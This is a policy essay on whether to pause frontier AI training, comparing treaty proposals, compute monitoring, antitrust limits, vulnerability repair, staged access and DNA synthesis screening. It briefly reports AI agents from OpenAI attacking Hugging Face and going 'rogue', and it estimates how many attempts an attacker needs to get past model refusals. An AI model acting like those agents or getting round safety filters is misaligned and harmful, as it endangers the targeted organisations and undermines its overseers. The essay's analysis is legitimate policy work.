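Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, by about four months overall. In July AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. Neither figure measures the gap in biology specifically. The gap behind the best models in existence is probably somewhat longer, because companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos from February to June.

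### What a partial pause would delay

If every developer of closed models stopped training for six months while the makers of open-weight models carried on, open models would still reach today's closed level in roughly four to seven months, because the closed models they are catching up with already exist. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI later found that it could take over a hardened network. If the July gap still holds, an open-weight model should match Astra between early January and early April 2027. A pause by closed developers starting in December would come too late to change that.

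The pause can delay only the next level of ability. Suppose closed developers would reach that level in month 6 without a pause and in month 12 with one. Without the pause, open models would reach it in month 10 if they trail by four months, or in month 13 if they trail by seven. With the pause, the date depends on how much the makers of open models rely on closed developers, for instance by copying their published methods or training on their models' answers. Open models reach the next level in month n + g + d × P, where n is the month closed developers would have reached it without a pause, g is the number of months by which open models trail, P is the length of the pause in months, and d is the share of the closed developers' delay that passes on to open models.

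| Month in which open models reach the next level | No reliance (d = 0) | Half (d = 0.5) | Complete (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month gap | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Seven-month gap | 13 | 16 | 19 |

With a four-month gap and no reliance, open models reach the next level two months before the companies that paused. Attackers would then have the new ability before the best closed models could help anyone defend against it. This happens whenever g is smaller than (1 − d) × P, so a longer pause by the same companies makes it more likely. In a two-year pause with a four-month gap and half reliance, open models would reach the next level in month 22 and the companies that paused in month 30.

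With half reliance, the effect of a six-month pause is less clear. The pause keeps the new ability out of open models for three extra months. But closed developers reach it only one month before open ones instead of four, so defenders lose most of their head start in using better tools. They gain overall only if they use the three extra months well.

The example assumes closed developers lose the full six months. If their researchers kept improving their methods during the pause, they would make up some of the time afterwards and the delay would be shorter. It also assumes all closed developers take part, including those in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

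### How far followers depend on leaders

The value of d is therefore crucial, and nobody has measured it. The best argument that it is high comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In a statement of 27 July 2026 on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. He also thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, a pause by the leaders would hold back both groups, because followers would soon run out of stronger models to learn from.

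Anthropic would benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation, so its account deserves some caution. There is also evidence that the followers are capable on their own. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley that month by coming close to the American frontier. A developer that close could probably manage at least part of the next step alone. It would be slower than the leaders were, because it would have to try ideas that fail instead of copying the ones that worked. The true value of d is probably well above zero and well below one.

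Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. If these measures widened the gap between leading and open models to a year, open models could not overtake the leaders during a six-month pause, even if their developers didn't rely on the leaders at all. But the measures could also make followers less dependent on the leaders, since a developer that can no longer copy has to learn to do the work itself.

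### The letter for open-weight models

A government could try to restrict open models instead. In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

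Two days later many technology companies published an opposing letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* and notes that OpenAI joined late. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a company can think open models are risky and still oppose a ban.

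The signatories admit that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models are not safe either, because attackers can breach them, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can.

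The attack on Hugging Face, which signed the letter, is good evidence that closed models are dangerous too, because OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents had done. But the attack does not show that publishing the same research model would have been safer, and anyone who downloaded the model could have run it with no monitoring.

The letter discusses cyber security but not biological weapons, where its argument is much weaker. Software companies can repair a flaw for every user in days, so broad access plausibly helps defenders. Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, fears that in biology it would help attackers. He thinks a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He accepts that open models expand access and competition, and says that Anthropic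 has never asked for a ban. He adds that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

Amodei's compulsory safety tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. An open model would have to pass before publication because, in The Next Web's summary of his view, a company cannot unpublish a file. He concedes that the tests would have to be global, because otherwise developers in other countries could publish untested models.

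Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. As Axios points out, companies with closed models gain when officials scrutinise open ones. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to many of the people who run open models.

The signatories' worry about concentration of power also matters for the design of a pause. A licence that allowed a few approved companies to continue would concentrate power, but a cap on the size of training runs need not, because it would hold back the largest developers and let smaller ones catch up to the limit.

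### Four plans for a wider pause

Supporters of a pause can accept the worked example and argue that it is a reason to include the followers in the pause. Four published plans describe how this might work.

PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve deployments and any training run above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. The group says individual countries can and should pause immediately, but it does not expect any of them to maintain a pause for long if their rivals continue.

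*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with two limits on the computation used to train AI systems. States would ban systems that took more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, in both civilian and military use, and would regulate those above 10²¹. They would meet at least once a year to review the upper limit, and they would have to rehearse stopping a dangerous training run and cutting off access to a dangerous model. A major gap is that the draft leaves enforcement mostly to an agency that the states would negotiate later. The preamble names both human misuse and loss of control as sources of danger.

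*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder, conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a computing threshold if they submitted to audits of those models, their security against theft and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. This plan is the closest of the four to coordinated pausing.

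It also depends most on good tests, and Scholefield and colleagues describe a dispute about what a test has to prove. Luca Righetti, whose model of biological risk appeared earlier, recommends designing tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade officials to pause. His example is a controlled trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon. Miotti and a co-author think developers should instead have to prove that a model is safe. The inconclusive laboratory trial of 2025 would have justified continuing under the first rule and stopping under the second.

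Scher and colleagues at MIRI have the most detailed plan. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body would run the system under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in person.

| Plan | New training | Enforcement | Models already released |
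|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Banned above 10²⁵ operations, a trillion parameters or GPT-4's abilities, unless the developer can guarantee safety | New agency like the IAEA | No specific rule |
| Miotti | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, regulated above 10²¹ | States report their own hardware; agency to be negotiated | Possession and use banned above 10²⁴ |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Allowed above a threshold if audits go well | Network of safety institutes that can order a pause | The oversight is of development |
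| Scher and colleagues | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, monitored above 10²² | Technical body; American and Chinese inspectors | Use continues; large modifications banned |

All four plans use computing power as a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, while training operations can be counted. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. That threshold is ten times the cap in the two strictest plans.

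The number of training operations is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability, and it gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about 2.1 years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

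### Finding the chips and checking their use

A cap on training is enforceable only if inspectors can find the computers. Scher and colleagues' proposal would require anyone with a computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to house it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

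Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with about 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulty with those below 100. To find smaller clusters, governments would use sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. They would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

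New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one type of machine needed to produce those processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from these few factories to a registered data centre. China's growing domestic chip industry is the main exception, and the longer an agreement took, the larger that exception would probably become.

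Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declaration. Training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a company limited to slow cables could serve its customers but not train a new model. Remote monitoring built into the chips might eventually replace many of the visits, but Scher and colleagues think it is probably two to five years away.

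If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for an inspection of a particular site, and the other would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But as drafted, the council decides by consensus and initially has only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. This seems a serious weakness in an agreement between governments that do not trust each other, though they would still have their own intelligence services and the inspectors already stationed at known sites.

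The draft allows countries to sabotage, seize or even bomb AI hardware if sanctions and diplomacy fail. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone can defend such force, but it is much harder to justify as a way to stop a model that might help criminals hack hospitals. Advocates whose case for a pause rests on misuse alone may therefore have to accept weaker enforcement.

### Copies that people already have

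The plans differ most over models that people have already downloaded. Miotti's draft would make it illegal to possess or use one above the limit. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above that limit, so everyone with a copy would be breaking the law. The draft does not explain how the police would find a file on a private computer. Companies might delete their copies because of the ban, but the people most likely to misuse a model are the most likely to keep it.

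Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published models and try only to stop them from improving those models much. They would ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on any model from before the agreement. They would leave training below 10²² operations unmonitored, and by their figures 16 H100s could do that much in about a week. That allowance is small compared with what it takes to build a frontier model, but it could still be enough to weaken a published model's safeguards or specialise it for an attack.

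If a wider pause also stopped open-weight developers, however, they might never match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027, and its abilities would remain behind a company's monitoring and access limits. This advantage over a partial pause is probably the best argument from misuse for a global one, but it weakens whenever somebody publishes a strong open model. Scher and colleagues also argue that once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control its use as well as the training of new ones, and controlling use requires more intrusive checks.

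Open models may need only months to catch up, while treaties usually take years. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms. A single defector also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because one company outside the agreement can make a dangerous model available to everyone by publishing its weights, whereas North Korea's bomb gave nuclear weapons to only one more government.

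### Would a pause need a surveillance state?

Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. He said that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). He would exempt specialised systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

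During the pause, companies could keep selling access to their existing models. They would also make those models more secure and reliable, close the loopholes that let users get round safeguards, and help to repair critical infrastructure. Unlike the 2023 letter, this proposal would use the extra time for work that bears directly on cyber attacks.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

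Hodak's objection is weak for the first years of a pause like the one Hendrycks described. The largest training runs take place in a small number of very large buildings, which inspectors can monitor without monitoring ordinary people. Nuclear facilities already have inspections of this kind. The IAEA monitors more than 700 of them, and the American nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant.

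The objection becomes stronger over time. If a forbidden training run needs 10,000 chips today and better methods cut that number to a third each year, it would need about 1,100 chips after two years and about 120 after four. Soon afterwards it would need fewer than 100, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters that small to be quite difficult to find. Faster chips would bring that date forward. They also warn that widely owned consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

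They propose slowing the trend by restricting research, which would require surveillance of a different group, AI researchers. Governments would interview them, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Surveillance on this scale would be far from exhaustive, but it would be a real loss of freedom for those people, and the number could grow if the ban spread to related fields.

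They also reply that the alternative could be worse for liberty, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unmatched power. This reply has little force for someone who wants a pause only to prevent misuse. That person has to weigh the monitoring of data centres and researchers against the harm from hackers and pathogens, and might reasonably accept inspections of the largest sites for a few years but not an open-ended ban on research.

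### The build-up of hardware

A pause can also make later progress faster. If governments stop large training runs but factories keep making AI chips, developers will have far more computing power when the pause ends than when it began. Suppose the computing power available for the largest run quadruples every year (an invented figure). The first run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it, and the first after two years could be 16 times as large. Defenders would face a sudden jump after a long quiet period, with no intermediate models from which to learn what was coming.

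The jump might be smaller in practice. Fewer companies would buy chips if they could not use them for the biggest runs, and developers would probably want to test their methods at intermediate sizes before spending so much on one model. But companies would still need chips to serve customers, especially in a pause like Hendrycks's that lets them keep selling access.

PauseAI accepts that a badly designed pause can backfire, and says governments should consider limits on how capable chips become. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the council could cap yearly production of AI chips at roughly the number needed to replace old ones and slightly expand approved uses. The cap is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement, but it would also reduce the jump when the pause ends. A simpler remedy would be to raise the training limit in steps instead of removing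 it at once. Each of these measures would complicate the pause, and a short voluntary stop by a few companies would include none of them.

### Why companies may not be free to agree

American antitrust law may block a joint pause even if all the leading companies want one. The main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are one of these kinds. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

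Felstead applies this to Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing. A company that pauses on its own takes little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the highest risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. He also points out that the firm commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause credible are the same evidence a court would use to show that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

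Safety may not be a sufficient defence against antitrust claims. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. But a company that relied on their sympathy could face years of litigation, claims for triple damages, and lawsuits by individual states even if the federal government chose not to sue.

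The government could remove much of the obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on agreements between competitors, and they could explain when a safety pause would be acceptable. A law requiring developers to stop at a given capability threshold would work better, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption, since AI companies could use a loose one as cover for ordinary collusion.

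Antitrust law is therefore a strong objection to a private pact but hardly an objection to legislation. It is a reason to ask Congress to order a pause, or to grant the power to order one, instead of asking the companies to pause.

### What governments are willing to do

The American government has sent mixed signals but has not supported a slowdown. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, President Trump raised the possibility of more controls on AI development, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-September he was resisting calls to slow down and attacking Anthropic.

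Money is one likely reason for the reluctance to pause. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of the American economy in 2027, so a decision that hurt the leading companies would probably hurt the whole country. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay. Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any possible technology, which makes an indefinite pause look pointless. It is a weaker argument against a temporary pause, since a delay can be useful even if the technology eventually arrives.

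Hendrycks is more hopeful. He said at the DealBook Summit that the November congressional elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI. He also said that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly, which is still far from passing a law.

China's participation matters at least as much, because Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September, describes the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank". On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could help after an attack like the one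 on Hugging Face, but it does not commit either country to slow down or admit inspectors.

Biological weapons may be a better subject for a first agreement than AI development in general. In his July statement, Amodei suggested that China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. An agreement on hacking is harder to reach, since both governments have reasons to want the best offensive tools. They could still agree not to let their companies publish models that help strangers make a pathogen, and each could check the other's compliance by testing the models that the other's companies publish.

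## Defence and narrower measures instead of a pause

A critic can accept that AI makes attacks easier and still think a pause is the wrong remedy. Defenders can find and repair software flaws with the same models that attackers use to find them. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs physical materials, and governments can restrict those without slowing AI development. If such measures work well enough, a pause would add little protection and would delay any benefits of the next models.

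### The defenders' window

The letter on cyber defence that OpenAI published in August 2026 applies this argument to hacking. Its signatories think defenders have a limited period, the "defenders' window", in which to fix weaknesses that have built up over many years. If the best models find old flaws that people missed, and software owners repair them, attackers who later get equally capable models have less to exploit.

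Defenders lose their head start when attackers obtain comparable models. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, so each new generation of closed models gives defenders roughly that long.

AI models have found many software flaws. In April Anthropic began giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because its data came from a limited number of partners.

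Repairs are far behind discoveries. The same announcement reported more than 9,300 patches released, according to the Italian news report *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (Punto Informatico). That is about 7% of the flaws found.

Anthropic also keeps a public record of possible flaws in open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November the company had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them individually. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, 5,276 remained, of which 217 (4%) had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November.

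The record probably misses some fixes. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis for the security company VulnCheck, has traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the record. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher than recorded, most of the findings would still be unfixed.

The main shortage is of people to check the findings. In October Anthropic said its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could track, the curl project had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

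Anthropic's best findings are much more reliable than that. By May outside security firms had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 findings they reviewed, or 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). But those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and the model was poor at judging severity. It rated eight of 27 catalogued flaws as critical, and reviewers upheld only one of those ratings, so a team that followed them would have worked on the wrong flaws first.

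The many duplicates are a hopeful sign for the window, because two searches would rarely overlap if the supply of flaws were almost endless. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely somebody else was to find and fix the flaw first. If people often find the same flaws independently, attackers probably would too, so each repair removes a flaw they could have used. This is only weak evidence that the supply can run out, since some duplicates may be repeat reports by Anthropic.

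### How fast repairs reach hospitals and utilities

A fix protects only the organisations that have installed it, and publishing it alerts attackers to the flaw. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its first use by attackers.

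Defenders take much longer. The first row of the table comes from the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The second comes from a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported in Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). The others come from two security companies, Detectify and Holm Security. Detectify's figures appear in Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026), and Holm Security's are in its own *Three years and counting* (2026).

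| Systems | Speed of repair |
|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers are known to use | Half still unrepaired after 87 days |
| European IT service providers | 45% took over three months to install critical patches on critical systems |
| Public bodies among Detectify's customers | 8.3% of serious flaws resolved within 90 days |
| Industrial systems | Typical open critical flaw became public over three years ago |

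If organisations fix flaws at a steady rate and take 87 days to fix half of them, they have fixed only about 5% after a week. Rapid7 reports that 71% of the exploitation it tracked had begun by then.

The figure for industrial systems makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because a count of open flaws leaves out flaws repaired within a day. The figure for public bodies doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one company's customers. Hospitals and water companies share many of the difficulties that Detectify's chief executive lists for public bodies, such as old equipment, slow purchasing and systems that are hard to switch off. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures such equipment, called the pace of repair in critical infrastructure "glacial" in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

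The window is therefore long enough for a large software company to patch its own products, but often too short for a hospital to install the patches. With a typical delay of about three months, a window of four to seven months allows one or two rounds of patching, not counting the time needed to find the flaw and write the patch.

One reason for less pessimism is that attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so an organisation that quickly repaired the right few could avoid much of the danger. Rapid7 counted 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026, and VulnCheck knows of only two exploited flaws among the 442 credited to Anthropic. Another reason is that Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in just 8% of the threat reports it tracked. But its figures stop in September, when the NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began to rise markedly.

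Organisations can also limit the damage while a flaw is open. The letter's signatories recommend other protections, called compensating controls, for systems that nobody can patch without disrupting essential services. An attack on users of PaperCut, a printing program, suggests how much this can help. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that an attacker using automated tools went from first preparations to a break-in within four hours, and eventually got into 395 organisations in 48 countries. But the attacker is known to have gained full control of the network at only 12 of them, and a firewall blocked at least one attempt. Advocates of a pause can cite the speed of the attack, and their critics can cite the small number of known complete takeovers.

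### Early access, identity checks and filters

The window exists only if defenders get the best models before attackers do. Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Two hundred organisations are very few compared with the world's hospitals and utilities, but starting with large suppliers still makes sense because one fix by Microsoft can protect every customer who installs it.

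Since October Anthropic has offered three levels of access, each with fewer restrictions and stricter checks than the one before. The first is for defensive work such as responding to an attack, and requires proof of identity. The second allows authorised attack tests, but only by organisations that pass company checks and use secure logins. The third covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the American government vet applicants together. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

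Under staged access, filters and refusals block ordinary customers' requests for help with attacks, while people who pass identity checks get more help. The arrangement targets misuse directly, and a developer can introduce it without delaying the next model.

However, filters can also block defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on commercial AI models hindered its work, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Information Age also credits that model with containing the agents, but gives no details to support this claim.

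Filters often obstruct defenders because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones. In an invented example, 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. A less strict filter would obstruct fewer defenders but let more attackers through. Identity checks can avoid this trade-off if defenders pass them in advance, but a company that applies in the middle of an attack may be approved too late.

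Most of the published evidence on how well filters work comes from the developers. OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, an attacker who made eight independent attempts to get round the safeguards would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two attempts would give better than even odds. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each refusal, or worse, because the developer can notice the pattern and close the account. Rapid7 has documented attackers who evaded safeguards. The NCSC has found criminals using illegally resold accounts, so identity checks do not keep everyone out either.

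These measures mostly make an attack slower and riskier for the attacker. That helps against ordinary crime, because many criminals will move on to something easier. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because one patient person could do enormous harm.

### Checking orders for DNA

Synthesis screening takes place after someone has whatever knowledge they need. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Because the check concerns the order, it works just as well if the customer used an open-weight model, or no AI at all.

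Companies formed a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009. The June letter, as FAI reproduces it, does not say how many suppliers screen, but voluntary screening leaves a gap even if most do. Suppose that 90% of suppliers screen and that each catches 95% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random would be caught about 86% of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen could order from them and never be caught. Voluntary screening therefore mainly stops careless attackers, and the case for a mandate is that it also stops those who look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

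The software has gaps too. In 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that screening tools could miss dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Updates to the tools then caught most of them. Defenders found and repaired this weakness first, but screening has to keep improving along with AI design tools.

Another gap is foreign supply. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and warns that customers could order from whichever country has the weakest rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to follow them to keep their American customers. Suppliers without American customers would not have this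 reason to comply.

Screening also can't stop someone who already has the material. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls screening one layer of protection among several. Another is managed access, which limits who can use the most sensitive biological tools.

### The American rules and bills

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also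 check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA will have to block any job that verified software has not approved.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a terrorist is unlikely to rely on federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for certification. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded researchers may find it simpler to screen all their customers, but they are not required to.

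A Senate bill, S. 3741, would close much of this gap. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it.

| | White House policy | Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | All suppliers that sell to American customers |
| How compliance is checked | NIST verifies the software and tests suppliers | Audits and tests that imitate an attacker |
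| Status in mid-November 2026 | Issued; in full force from October 2027 | Not passed |

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the bill's audits and tests. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* says the secretary of commerce would have to write the binding rules. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. An older House bill, H.R. 3029, got through committee in April 2025, but it concerns voluntary standards.

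NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Some states may act sooner. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a similar bill in California, but argues that customers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules.

No working screening law exists, so this alternative to a pause has yet to be achieved too. Even the narrower policy came 15 months after the deadline in the presidential order that called for it. Still, a screening mandate has unusually broad support, and a government that cannot pass one is unlikely to manage a worldwide halt to AI training.

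### What a pause would cost

A pause on training would make people wait for improvements, including better tools for medicine, research and defence.

There is some evidence of how much that improvement helps cyber defence. Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find about 12 times as many flaws in Firefox as an earlier Claude model had. If Anthropic had paused before training Mythos Preview, its partners would probably have found far fewer of the 129,000 flaws they reported by July. However, only about 7% of the flaws had led to patches by October. Finding more flaws helps defenders less if they cannot repair the ones they already know about. Defenders would therefore lose less from a pause than one might expect from the number of findings, unless the next models were also much better at checking and writing repairs.

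A pause could do much more harm in medicine, but that harm is harder to measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delayed models would have saved 20,000 lives a year by speeding up research. A six-month pause would then lead to about 10,000 deaths. To save as many lives, the pause would have to lower the chance of an epidemic that would kill 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, or the chance of one that would kill 100,000 people by 10 percentage points.

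The forecasters described earlier put the chance of a human-caused outbreak on at least that scale in 2028 at no more than about 0.2%. With these invented benefits, preventing outbreaks of roughly that size could not justify the pause, though preventing much deadlier ones might. The result also depends on the figure of 20,000 lives, which could be far too high. Laboratory work, clinical trials and official approval all take time, so a six-month delay in AI may delay treatments by much less. Hendrycks proposes an exemption for specialised scientific systems, which would further reduce the harm from delay.

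Frazier (2026) argues in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that poorly written laws could stifle the innovation needed to solve society's most pressing problems. He wants regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", and approves of the advice in Amodei's January essay to "intervene as surgically as possible". Synthesis screening fits that advice very well because its burden falls on the sale of a dangerous product, whereas a general pause would stop harmless uses along with harmful ones.

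Waiting for proof is riskier with biological weapons than with cyber attacks. Even so, less disruptive measures, such as screening DNA synthesis orders, are easier to justify on weak evidence than a pause.

### Using a pause for repairs

Supporters of a pause can use the figures on slow repair to answer their critics. If new models find flaws faster than people can fix them, and attackers begin using a flaw within days, then defenders need more time.

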